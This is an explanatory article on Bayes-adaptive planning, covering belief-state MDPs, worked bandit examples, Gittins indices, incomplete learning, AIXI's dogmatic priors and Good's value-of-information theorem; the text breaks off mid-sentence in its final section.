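# Bayes-Adaptive Planning: Agents That Model Their Own Future Belief Updates

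## What does it mean to plan over one's own future beliefs?

Bayes-adaptive planning is a way for an agent to choose actions when it only partly knows how its world works. The agent holds a probability distribution over what the world may be like. Before it acts, it calculates how each possible observation would change that distribution and what it would then do. It counts the benefit of those better-informed later choices when it compares its current options. The idea grew out of the statistics and control engineering of the 1950s and 1960s. Today it is studied mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with agents that learn to act from rewards.

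### Markov decision processes

The standard model of a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) use an online shop as an example in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. The state is the information the shop has about a customer, including the shopping cart; the action is the product the shop suggests next; and the reward is the profit when the customer checks out.

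A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over the horizon, which is the number of steps the agent has to act. Where the process has no fixed end, a reward t steps away counts only γᵗ times its size, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the sum stays finite. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. The best achievable value, V\*, satisfies an equation that carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

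V\*(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) }, where the sum is over next states s′.

The value of a state is thus the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to. If the shop knows how customers respond to each suggestion, it can solve this equation and has nothing left to learn. Otherwise, it faces the exploration–exploitation trade-off, where it must choose between suggesting what has sold best so far and trying something that may sell worse but would teach it more about its customers.

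### Beliefs that serve as states

The Bayesian treatment starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible worlds w before any data. An observation o turns the prior into a posterior by Bayes' rule:

P(w | o) = P(o | w) P(w) / P(o).

After each observation, the agent raises the probability of worlds in which that observation was likely and lowers the probability of the others. The resulting posterior becomes the prior for the next observation. "Belief" here means this posterior, the agent's probability distribution over possible worlds given everything it has observed so far. A "belief update" is the change in that distribution after a new observation.

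Beliefs enter planning most plainly where the agent cannot see the state. Karl Johan Åström gave an early general treatment in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), and such problems now go by the name of partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. The agent receives only observations that depend on the hidden state, and must infer the rest. After taking action a and observing o, it moves its old belief b forward through the transition rule and then reweights the result by how well each state explains the observation:

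b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), with the sum running over the old states s.

Although the state is hidden, the agent can compute its belief about it. This belief contains all the past information relevant to the next observation, so the probabilities of the next belief depend only on the current belief and the action. These are the two properties a state needs in an ordinary MDP. As Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note, treating beliefs as states doesn't make the problem easier to compute, but it does mean that MDP theory, including Bellman's equation, still applies.

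An agent that sees the state but does not know the transition rule is in a similar position, because the true rule acts as a hidden part of the state that never changes. A Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) is the planning problem whose state combines the physical state with the agent's current belief, or with the history that produced that belief. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return in this problem. It is optimal relative to the prior. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) points out that an agent that knew the true model would do at least as well in expectation.

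### Three pulls, two arms

The simplest problems of this sort are bandit problems, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The physical state stays fixed, and only the agent's belief changes. Suppose an agent has three pulls to divide between two arms. The safe arm gives a reward of 0.55 every time. The uncertain arm gives a reward of 1 with some probability θ and 0 otherwise, and the agent has a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to maximize its expected total reward, without discounting.

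The uncertain arm starts with an expected payoff of 1/2, slightly less than the safe arm's. One success reweights each value of θ in proportion to θ, which raises the expected payoff to ∫θ² dθ / ∫θ dθ = (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. One failure would instead lower it to 1/3. After m successes and n failures, the expected payoff is (m + 1)/(m + n + 2). The order of the results doesn't matter, so the two counts describe the whole belief, which is a Beta distribution (the uniform prior is the case m = n = 0). Duff and Barto draw a decision tree with the same fractions in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, with 1/2 at the root and 2/3 or 1/3 one step later, for a process with two states and unknown transition probabilities.

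The average of the two possible beliefs, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each result is, equals the belief it started with: 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2. This is the martingale property, and it holds for every Bayesian agent. For any world w and any action a, the proof is one line:

Σ P(o | a) P(w | o, a) = Σ P(w, o | a) = P(w), with both sums running over the observations o.

The last step assumes that choosing an action is not itself evidence about the world. The property also holds over multiple steps. After two pulls of the uncertain arm, the expected payoff will be 3/4, 1/2 or 1/4, each with probability 1/3, so the average is again 1/2.

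The agent's expected future estimate equals its current estimate only when the average is taken over the agent's own probabilities. A bystander who knew that θ is 0.9 would expect the first pull of the uncertain arm to raise the agent's estimate from 1/2 to about 0.63 on average. Actions can also differ in how informative they are, even though the agent's expected estimate is the same for each. Pulling the safe arm leaves the estimate at 1/2, while pulling the uncertain arm moves it to either 2/3 or 1/3. The agent cannot expect to become more optimistic on average, but it can predict how much its estimate could vary after each action.

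### Three kinds of planner

Agents that all use Bayes' rule correctly can still plan in very different ways. In the crudest approach, fixed-belief planning, the agent updates its belief after each real step but plans as if that belief would never change. Duff and Barto describe the standard version, which engineers call certainty equivalence. The agent replaces each unknown quantity with its mean under the current belief, computes the best policy for the resulting model, takes one action, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and starts again.

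In the three-pull problem, such an agent compares 0.50 with 0.55 and pulls the safe arm. It learns nothing from that pull, so it makes the same comparison twice more and finishes with 1.65. Even if θ were 0.9, it would never find out. If the safe arm paid only 0.45, the same agent would start on the uncertain arm and switch after a failure. It would then learn something useful, but not because it had planned to. Tse (1974) calls this kind of learning "accidental" in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*.

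One common fix is to add a bonus to the reward of actions the agent has seldom tried, and to shrink the bonus as the number of trials grows. With a bonus of 0.10, the untried, uncertain arm scores 0.60 and the agent pulls it. It would do the same with only one pull in total, when no later choice could use the result and the expected loss is 0.05. With a bonus of 0.04, it would never pull the uncertain arm, even with a thousand pulls ahead of it. A designer can tie the bonus to the number of pulls left, but then the designer, rather than the agent, has worked out what the information is worth. Guez and colleagues acknowledge that some bonus methods have performance guarantees after a polynomial number of steps, but they object that early behavior is very sensitive to the exact bonus and that it is hard to turn detailed prior knowledge into a bonus.

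A Bayes-adaptive planner needs no exploration bonus. Before the first pull, it considers both possible results. After a success, it would estimate the uncertain arm's success rate at 2/3 and pull that arm again. After a failure, it would estimate the rate at 1/3 and switch to the safe arm. It includes the value of these two continuations when it compares the arms, and in this problem that is enough to make it pull the uncertain arm first. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) classifies such methods as "deliberate exploration", separate from methods that rely on bonuses or optimism. Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, has a related distinction between sophisticated agents, which predict their own future beliefs and choices, and naive agents, which do not.

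Control engineers made this distinction earlier. In Tse's terms, a "feedback" controller uses only past measurements, while a "closed-loop" controller also accounts for future ones. It assigns probabilities to their possible results, and *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) shows how a controller can use those probabilities to estimate a measurement's value before taking it.

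Bar-Shalom and Tse also tested controllers on steering a simple system over two steps without knowing its gain, that is, how strongly and in which direction the control moves it. In one of their seven cases, the prior mean of the gain was zero. The certainty-equivalence controller, which treats the mean as the true gain, therefore set the first control to zero, learned nothing about the gain, and had an average cost of 24.10 over 10,000 simulated runs. Their approximate closed-loop controller pushed the system to learn how it would respond, and its cost was 18.70, against 17.60 for the best first move they could find by search. In the other six cases, a feedback controller that optimized without regard to future measurements had a slightly lower cost than theirs. They attributed this to the short horizon and to accidental learning, which supplied information about the gain anyway.

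Planning over future beliefs therefore helps only when the agent's actions affect what it will learn and it still has time to use what it learns. Tse gives the example of linear systems with known parameters, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, where such planning makes no difference. In these systems, the controller's actions do not affect its future uncertainty about the state, and certainty equivalence is optimal.

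Of these planners, only the Bayes-adaptive one represents its own future beliefs. A fixed-belief planner needs only a model of the arms. A bonus planner also keeps counts, which reflect what it currently knows, but its calculation includes no belief that it does not yet hold. To evaluate the first pull, the Bayes-adaptive planner needs statements such as "after a failure, my estimate will be 1/3 and I will choose the safe arm", which predict both its belief and its choice. This is a self-model only in a thin sense. It covers just the agent's beliefs about θ and the choices that follow from them, and it assumes that the agent will apply Bayes' rule without error and then choose as well as it can.

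### Where the idea comes from

Bandit problems go back to William R. Thompson in 1933, and Bellman took them up in 1956. *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, a RAND Corporation paper by Bellman and Kalaba (1959), gives the general construction. It defines the state as a physical point and an "information pattern", a probability distribution for the outcomes of decisions. After each decision, the controller observes the new physical point and works out the new distribution. In the paper's example, a system receives a random push of 1 or 0 at every step, and the probability of a 1 is unknown. The information pattern reduces to two counts, m ones and n zeros, just as in the three-pull problem. The cost with N steps to go then depends on the cost with N − 1 steps to go at the counts (m + 1, n) and (m, n + 1), which represent the two beliefs the controller might hold one step later.

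Alexander Feldbaum published his theory of dual control in Moscow in 1960. He had organized a laboratory for "search and self-adjusting systems" at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, according to the biographical page *Alexander A. Feldbaum* of the Institute of Control Sciences. The control is dual because the controller has to steer the system and investigate it at the same time, and these aims can conflict. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, which solves equations like Bellman's step by step, gives the best compromise in principle, though the calculation is often impractical.

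Operations researchers then worked out the case of Markov decision processes. Edward Silver's doctoral thesis, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963), gave a Bayesian treatment. Martin's book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967) began as a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the idea in the 1990s. Duff and Barto called the pair of physical state and information pattern a "hyperstate" and warned that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the horizon. The term "Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process" appears in the subtitle of Michael Duff's doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts, *Optimal learning* (2002). Guez and colleagues credit the formulation to Martin and Duff.

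## How does a planning problem include future learning?

To plan over its own beliefs, an agent needs a planning problem in which its actions change those beliefs, such as the BAMDP. The original problem is an MDP with states s, actions a and a known reward r(s, a). The agent doesn't know the transition rule, but it has a prior over possible worlds w, each with its own rule P(s′ | s, a, w). The BAMDP replaces this problem with a second MDP whose transition rule the agent knows, so in principle any method for solving MDPs also applies to the learning problem.

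### Building the BAMDP

The first change is to the state. Guez and colleagues use the pair (s, h), where h is the full history of states and actions so far. Bayes' rule gives exactly one posterior P(w | h) for each history, so an agent that keeps the history can always recover its belief.

Next comes the transition rule. Suppose the agent is in state s with history h and takes action a. It averages the rules of all the possible worlds, weighting each world by its current probability:

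P(s′ | s, a, h) = ∫ P(s′ | s, a, w) P(w | h) dw.

With this probability, the physical state becomes s′ and the history becomes has′, the old history h with the action a and the new state s′ added at the end. This is the only new history possible for that action and new state.

The reward is still r(s, a), so the agent earns nothing for learning as such. Bellman's equation for the new problem is:

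V\*(s, h) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, h) V\*(s′, has′) }, where the sum is over next states s′.

A Bayes-optimal policy picks an action that achieves this maximum at every pair (s, h). The equation computes the value of each future state using the belief the agent would hold on reaching it.

The average in the transition rule combines chance within a world with ignorance about which world is the real one. A fair coin and an arm with a uniform prior both have a 1/2 chance of success on a single step, so the two kinds of uncertainty are interchangeable there. Over two steps, the coin succeeds twice with probability 1/4, but the arm does so with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, because a first success makes a second more likely. The planner accounts for this because the state includes the history.

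The agent also knows the rule by which its beliefs will change. It can't tell which state will come next, but it can work out exactly what it would believe after each possible one. In *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning*, Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011) express this by splitting the transition probability into two factors. The first is the probability of the next physical state. The second is the probability of the next belief given that state, which is always 0 or 1.

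### Keeping counts instead of histories

Histories get long. When there is a finite number of states, the agent can usually replace them with counts. Most authors use a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. For every transition from s to s′ under action a, the agent keeps a number φ(s, a, s′). The starting numbers express the prior, and each observed transition adds one to its own count. The predicted probability of s′ is its share of the total:

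P(s′ | s, a, φ) = φ(s, a, s′) / Σ φ(s, a, s″), where the sum is over all states s″.

Bellman's equation then becomes

V\*(s, φ) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, φ) V\*(s′, φ′) },

where φ′ is φ with one added to the count for (s, a, s′).

In the online shop example, a customer has a laptop in the cart and the shop suggests a bag. The customer may add the bag, keep browsing or check out. The shop starts with a count of 1 for each, so each has probability 1/3. If the customer adds the bag, the counts become 2, 1 and 1, and the probabilities for the next such customer are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. When the shop plans its first suggestion, it includes these later probabilities in the branch where the customer adds the bag.

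This convenience depends on the standard prior's strong assumption that every pair of state and action is a separate unknown. Under that assumption, the shop learns nothing about bags with phones from selling a bag with a laptop. The shop would learn faster with a prior that links the two, but simple counts might no longer describe its belief. Ross and colleagues also note that the method extends to unknown rewards. The agent adds its belief about the rewards to the state and plans with the expected reward under that belief. The three-pull problem is an example.

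### The three-pull problem, solved

As before, the safe arm pays 0.55, and after m successes and n failures the uncertain arm has an expected payoff of p = (m + 1)/(m + n + 2). Write V_k(m, n) for the best expected total with k pulls left. With no pulls left it is zero, and otherwise

V_k(m, n) = max { 0.55 + V_{k−1}(m, n), p [1 + V_{k−1}(m + 1, n)] + (1 − p) V_{k−1}(m, n + 1) }.

The first option is the safe arm and the second is the uncertain arm. Backward induction starts with the last pull, where no future remains to consider, and works back to the first. The agent can face only ten situations:

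| Pulls left | Results from the uncertain arm so far | Its expected payoff | Total if safe arm next | Total if uncertain arm next | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 0.550 | 0.500 | safe |
| 1 | one success | 2/3 | 0.550 | 0.667 | uncertain |
| 1 | one failure | 1/3 | 0.550 | 0.333 | safe |
| 1 | two successes | 3/4 | 0.550 | 0.750 | uncertain |
| 1 | one of each | 1/2 | 0.550 | 0.500 | safe |
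| 1 | two failures | 1/4 | 0.550 | 0.250 | safe |
| 2 | none | 1/2 | 1.100 | 1.108 | uncertain |
| 2 | one success | 2/3 | 1.217 | 1.350 | uncertain |
| 2 | one failure | 1/3 | 1.100 | 0.883 | safe |
| 3 | none | 1/2 | 1.658 | 1.725 | uncertain |

The case of two pulls left after one success shows how the rows connect. The uncertain arm has an expected payoff of 2/3 on this pull. With probability 2/3 it succeeds again, and the last pull is then worth 0.75. With probability 1/3 it fails, and the agent takes the safe 0.55. The total is 2/3 + 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.55 = 1.35. After one failure, the agent does best by using the safe arm for both remaining pulls, which yields 1.10. Pulling the uncertain arm first is therefore worth 1/2 + 1/2 × 1.35 + 1/2 × 1.10 = 1.725.

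Always taking the safe arm gives 1.65. An agent that knew θ, the uncertain arm's success rate, from the start would average about 1.95, so the planning agent's average of 1.725 closes a little under a quarter of that gap. The planning agent beats the safe total only when its first two pulls succeed, which happens a third of the time, and it then finishes with 2 or 3. Half the time the first pull fails and it ends with 1.10. One time in six it sees a success and then a failure and ends with 1.55.

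### Exploration without a bonus

The agent starts with the arm that has the lower expected payoff, even though the table includes no separate reward for exploring. Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues (2006) explain why in *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* by writing two versions of Bellman's equation. The first calculates the value of the next state using the belief the agent would have after seeing that state. The second, which describes fixed-belief planning, uses the agent's current belief but is otherwise identical.

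With the second equation, pulling the uncertain arm first in the three-pull problem has a value of 0.50 + 1.10 = 1.60, compared with 1.65 for the safe arm. With the first equation, the uncertain arm has the higher value, 1.725 compared with 1.658. Pulling it first gives up 0.05 in immediate reward but raises the expected total of the other two pulls from 1.108 to 1.225, and this increase of 0.117 is the value of information.

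The planner also explores less when less time is left. With two pulls left and no results yet, the uncertain arm is ahead by only 0.008, and with one pull left it is behind. A low discount factor γ has a similar effect because it makes later rewards too small to justify much exploration. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014), in *Better Optimism By Bayes*, add that the planner never labels an action as exploring or exploiting. It chose the first pull because that option had the larger total, though an observer might call the choice exploration.

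### Solving one arm at a time

With one uncertain arm and three pulls, the whole problem fits in ten rows. Listing every state this way quickly becomes impossible as arms are added, because each state must include the counts for all of them. Ten uncertain arms have twenty counts, and after fifty pulls there are more than 10¹⁶ possible combinations of those counts.

John Gittins found a way around this in 1979 for an endless series of pulls with discounted rewards. His theorem, as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues state it, gives each arm i a number that depends only on the belief about that arm:

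G_i = max over stopping rules τ of E[discounted reward from arm i before τ] / E[discounted number of pulls before τ].

A stopping rule specifies when the agent stops pulling the arm, given the results so far. The index is thus the highest average reward per pull that the agent can get from the arm if it can stop at any time. The Bayes-optimal policy always pulls the arm with the highest index.

The three-pull problem has only one uncertain arm, and the same ratio works there without discounting. The best stopping rule is to quit at the first failure, which gives an expected reward of 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 13/12 over an expected 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6 pulls. The ratio is 13/22, or about 0.59, so the agent should try the uncertain arm first whenever the safe arm gives less than that per pull. The threshold would be 5/9 with two pulls in total and 1/2 with one. The amount above 1/2 acts as an exploration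 bonus that follows from the calculation, so a designer doesn't have to choose it.

Each arm has its own index, so the work grows in proportion to the number of arms. Within fifty pulls, a single arm can reach only 1,326 different pairs of counts. Treating the arms separately works because a pull changes the belief about one arm and leaves the others as they were, so an arm the agent ignores today will be just as good a prospect later. The theorem does not apply when one arm's results carry information about another, or when arms change without being pulled. It also does not cover the general BAMDP, in which an action moves the agent to a new physical state with different options.

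### Why the general problem grows out of reach

A BAMDP has infinitely many states because the counts can keep rising, but from any one state the agent can reach only a finite number in one step. Ross and colleagues point out that an exact solution is therefore possible for any finite horizon and starting belief. The obstacle is the exponential growth that Duff and Barto warned about. According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, if every physical state can lead to every other, there are |S|ᵗ reachable states at horizon t, where |S| is the number of physical states, so ten physical states and twenty steps would give 10²⁰ reachable states.

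A second difficulty is computing the probability of the next state, which requires the planner to average over all the worlds it considers possible. This takes one division with Dirichlet counts, but the average may have no simple formula with richer priors, such as one that links bags for laptops to bags for phones. The planner needs this average at every branch of the tree.

Hidden states add a third difficulty. Ross and colleagues extend the BAMDP to agents that can't observe the physical state and call the result a Bayes-adaptive POMDP. Such an agent doesn't know which transition has just occurred, so it doesn't know which count to increase. They therefore make the counts part of the hidden state. The agent keeps a belief over triples (s, φ, ψ), where s is the current physical state, φ holds the counts for transitions and ψ holds the counts for observations. Each possible sequence of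 hidden states determines a triple, because it fixes which counts to increase. The agent weights each sequence by how well it explains the observations.

In the Tiger test problem, a tiger sits behind one of two doors. The agent can open a door or listen, but its hearing is unreliable and it doesn't know how unreliable. For each door the tiger could be behind, the prior has counts of 5 for hearing correctly and 3 for hearing incorrectly, which implies an accuracy of 62.5%. The true accuracy is 85%. Suppose the agent thinks both doors equally likely and then hears the tiger on the left twice. If the tiger is on the left, the agent has heard correctly both times, and its counts for that door are now 7 and 3. If the tiger is on the right, the agent has been wrong twice, and its counts for that door are 5 and 5. Bayes' rule gives these possibilities probabilities of 5/7 and 2/7. The agent learns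 about both the tiger's location and its own hearing from the same sounds, and each conclusion depends on the other.

In Tiger, the agent has only two possibilities to track until it opens a door, because the tiger doesn't move while the agent listens. In general, the number of triples can reach |S|ᵗ⁺¹ after t steps, so a problem with two hidden states can produce about two million triples after twenty steps if the state may change at every step. Planning ahead multiplies the work because each step branches on every combination of action and observation. Tiger has three actions and two observations, so a three-step lookahead has 216 branches and a ten-step lookahead has about 60 million.

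Ross and colleagues prove that a planner can stop increasing its counts at some maximum and lose only a small, bounded amount of value. This works because an extra observation noticeably changes an estimate of 5/8 but hardly changes an estimate of 500/800. Limiting the counts makes the problem finite, but it is often still too large to solve, so practical planners search only part of the tree.

### A Bayes-optimal agent can settle on the wrong arm

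An agent that solves its planning problem perfectly can still be wrong about the world. After one failure in the three-pull problem, the agent switches to the safe arm for good. Its belief at that point has density 2(1 − θ), so the probability that θ is above 0.55, which would make the abandoned arm the better one, is 0.45², or about 20%. The agent still switches because another try would lower its expected total for the last two pulls from 1.10 to 0.88.

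Such errors can persist even with unlimited time if the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose the pulls never end, γ is 0.9, and the uncertain arm has failed twice with no successes. Its expected payoff is now 1/4, which is 0.30 less than the safe arm's. Even if one more try would reveal θ exactly, the average gain on each later pull would be 0.45⁴/4, or about 0.01. The discounted sum of those gains is about 0.09, which is less than the 0.30 the agent would give up by trying. The agent therefore takes the safe arm, learns nothing from it, and faces the same comparison at every later pull.

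An arm with θ = 0.6 is better than the safe arm, but it starts with two failures 16% of the time, and the agent then never learns that the arm is better. Raising γ to 0.99 makes this error rarer but doesn't eliminate it, because the same argument applies after four straight failures, which happen to this arm 2.6% of the time.

Economists call this incomplete learning. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) models a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price, with each possible price as an arm of a bandit. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) summarizes the result that a seller with a finite set of prices may never learn the true demand, even when following the optimal policy.

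Having more prices to choose from doesn't necessarily help. In one of Harrison and colleagues' examples, the share of customers who buy at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, half of the customers buy in both cases, so the seller can't learn from sales which case is true. If the seller gives the second case a probability of 2/3, a price of 1 also maximizes the expected revenue from the next customer. A seller who looks no further ahead will charge 1 forever and earn 0.50 per customer, when the right price would earn 0.54 in the first case or 0.53 in the second. Harrison and colleagues report that McLennan (1984) found cases with two linear demand curves in which even the policy that maximizes expected discounted revenue over time can end up at the uninformative price.

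Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, show more generally that the agent's beliefs converge under broad conditions, but not necessarily to the truth. Whether it is optimal to learn everything depends on the problem.

### Priors that stop AIXI from exploring

In these examples the agent explores for a while and then stops, but an agent with a bad enough prior may never explore at all. The clearest case involves AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal Bayesian agent. AIXI gives every computable environment a positive prior probability and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. Its prior depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, because environments with shorter programs on that machine get more weight.

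The choice of universal Turing machine matters little for pure prediction. A predictor that uses a universal prior makes a limited number of errors on a computable sequence, and a different machine changes that limit only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Leike and Hutter's main construction is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any computable policy π, however poor. It uses an environment that behaves like AIXI's original mixture of environments as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation, an outcome they call "hell". The dogmatic prior gives this environment a relative weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the original mixture a weight of ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number.

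As long as the agent obeys π, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so the probability of hell never changes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the value is a weighted average of them, a deviation is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent will therefore obey π whenever it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.1, it gives hell a probability of about 91% and keeps obeying as long as it expects an average reward above 0.1 from π. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to sets of environments that don't include the mixture itself.

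The new prior still gives every computable environment a positive probability. A prior this broad is often enough for a Bayesian to learn the truth from ordinary data. Ross and colleagues describe the standard result that, for well-behaved families of models, the posterior converges on the true parameter if the prior gives every neighborhood of it positive probability. But this result assumes that informative data keep arriving. A dogmatic AIXI chooses the actions that determine what data it receives, and it expects a catastrophe from the only action that could correct its beliefs.

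Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", under which an agent with a finite lifetime considers all policies equally good. They concede that this prior is unnatural, since it needs a machine whose shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime. They note past attempts to determine which machines are natural, but write that no answer is in sight.

### What defenders of Bayes-optimality reply

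Defenders of Bayes-optimal planning can accept all of these theorems and still deny that they show a fault in the planning. A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes expected return, and learning the truth matters only as a means to that. The expected return of 1.725 already accounts for the 20% chance of abandoning the better arm, and no other policy does better on average over the prior. In *Better Optimism By Bayes*, Guez and colleagues contrast this goal with that of methods designed to find the best policy eventually. When early rewards count for more than late ones, the early reward lost in finding the best policy can outweigh the later gains.

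In *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, Easley and Kiefer (1989) prove a result that makes incomplete learning look less serious. For any chosen margin, some policy within that margin of the optimum lets the agent learn every parameter that the data can identify. In the two-arm case, the agent might do this by trying the uncertain arm at rare and increasingly distant times, since discounting would make the total loss in return as small as it likes. Under other policies within the same margin, the agent never learns the truth, so return alone gives it little reason to prefer either kind.

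The usual reply to concerns about bad priors is that a designer should choose a better one, and that a prior can be quite wrong and still be useful. Guez and colleagues tested this with records of 8,124 mushrooms, about half of them edible. At each step the agent saw a mushroom's attributes and could eat or ignore it, with a reward of 5 for eating an edible mushroom and a penalty of 15 for eating a poisonous one. Although the agent's statistical model did not match the process that had produced the data, an approximate Bayes-adaptive planner that started with no examples earned a positive return, while eating at random would lose about 4.6 per mushroom. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one task and a prior that was broad, though inaccurate, so it is little evidence about how a planner would perform with a prior that predicts disaster for every experiment.

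Harrison and colleagues modified the shortsighted pricing policy in two simple ways. With either change, the expected loss compared with a seller who knows the demand stayed below a fixed limit, however many customers came. The modified policies did so well in their simulations that they saw no practical point in searching for an exactly optimal policy. Their analysis covers only two possible demand curves, so it doesn't settle whether that search is worthwhile for larger problems.

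Leike and Hutter mention remedies for AIXI that add exploration from outside the Bayesian calculation, such as an exploration component or a bias toward optimistic environments. A dogmatic agent would regard any of these as a mistake, and it would be right if hell were real. Anyone who recommends them is therefore relying on a different prior from the agent's, one in which most experiments are survivable.

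## When does such an agent want information, and when does it avoid it?

The agents in the earlier examples had to give up some expected reward to learn anything. Suppose instead that, before a single choice between the two arms, the agent may watch one pull of the uncertain arm without using up its own pull. A short proof shows that an ordinary Bayesian agent should always watch. But the proof relies on several assumptions, and if any one of them fails, the information can do harm.

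### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the proof in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). His theorem is that free evidence cannot lower the expected utility of an agent that remains able to ignore it. Let U(a, w) be the utility of action a in world w. An agent that chooses now can expect

max over a of Σ P(w) U(a, w), with the sum running over the worlds w.

If it waits for an observation o, it will choose with the belief P(w | o). Before it looks, it can therefore expect

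Σ P(o) max over a of { Σ P(w | o) U(a, w) }, with the outer sum running over the observations o.

Let g(a, o) be Σ P(w, o) U(a, w), again summed over w. Since P(o) P(w | o) = P(w, o), looking first is worth Σ max g(a, o), where the agent picks the best action for each observation and the sum is over observations. Choosing now is worth max Σ g(a, o), because the agent must pick one action for all observations. Looking first is worth at least as much as choosing now, because the best action for each observation does at least as well there as any single action would. It is worth strictly more unless one action is best after every observation the agent thinks possible.

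In the example, the agent sees a success half the time and then takes the uncertain arm, with an expected payoff of 2/3. Otherwise it takes the safe 0.55. Its average payoff is 0.608, so the observation is worth 0.058. The uncertain arm was ahead by only 0.008 with two pulls left because trying it provided information worth 0.058 but gave up 0.05 in immediate reward.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms presents the same argument as a graph, which plots the expected utility of the agent's best action against its belief. Each action's expected utility is a straight line, and the curve is convex because it follows whichever line is highest. By the martingale property, the agent's possible later beliefs average out to its present one, and the average height of a convex curve at several points is never below its height at their average. Skyrms describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in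 which Frank Ramsey used this convexity. Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

Good assumed that the agent becomes certain of what it observes. But a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight may only make it more probable that the cloth is green. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's theorem to such cases, using Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. Skyrms dropped the updating rule and kept only a condition of trust: the agent's present probability for a claim, given that its later probability for the claim will be x, is also x. This condition implies the martingale property but is stronger than it.

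### What the proof assumes

The standard version of the proof needs all of the following:

- Looking costs nothing and changes neither the world nor the available actions. This includes changes that come about because someone else knows that the agent has looked.
- The agent's choice of action is not evidence about which world it is in.
- The agent maximizes expected utility.
- The agent has a single prior, and its probabilities still add up correctly when there are infinitely many possible observations.
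- The possible observations exclude one another, and the agent can tell which one it has made.
- The agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action.

Skyrms illustrates the first assumption with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked if he is sure the match is dry, Costello says he lit it a little while ago to check. The last assumption is the thin self-model that every Bayes-adaptive planner has.

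### What an observation is worth

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) shows how to put a price on an observation. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after the observation minus that of choosing before it. An agent should buy the observation if it costs less than this, with cost and utility in the same units. In the example, the agent should pay 0.05 for the observation but not 0.06.

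Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, describes the three versions that analysts commonly use. The value of perfect information is the value of learning everything relevant, which here includes the result of the next pull. An agent that knew this result would average 0.775, so the information is worth 0.225. The value of partial perfect information is the value of learning one unknown exactly. Learning θ, the uncertain arm's success rate, is worth 0.101. The value of sample information is the value of some data. One look is worth 0.058 and two are worth 0.067, so the second adds less than 0.01.

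Howard's value depends on the decision. A ranking of experiments that holds for every decision comes from the statistician David Blackwell, who published it in 1951 and 1953. One experiment is at least as informative as another if the second is a "garbling" of the first, meaning that someone could produce the second result f by adding noise to the first result e without knowing the true world:

P(f | w) = Σ G(f | e) P(e | w), with the sum running over the results e.

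The noise rule G must not depend on w. Blackwell proved that such a G exists exactly when every Bayesian who maximizes expected utility does at least as well with the first experiment, whatever the decision. Good's theorem is the special case in which the second experiment always gives the same result.

If a screen reverses the result of the look 20% of the time, the value of the look falls from 0.058 to 0.025. If the screen reverses the result between 35% and 65% of the time, the look is worth nothing, because the agent takes the safe arm whatever it sees. If the screen always reverses the result, the look is worth 0.058 again, because an agent that knows about the screen can reverse it back.

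Many pairs of experiments cannot be ranked in this order. For example, one test might reveal whether θ is above 0.5, and another whether it is above 0.8. If the safe arm pays 0.55, the first test is worth more (0.10, compared with 0.07 for the second). If the safe arm pays 0.80, the second test is worth 0.02 and the first is worth nothing.

### Where this value sits in Bellman's equation

In a bandit problem, Howard's value is part of the term for future rewards. With k pulls left, the information from a pull is worth

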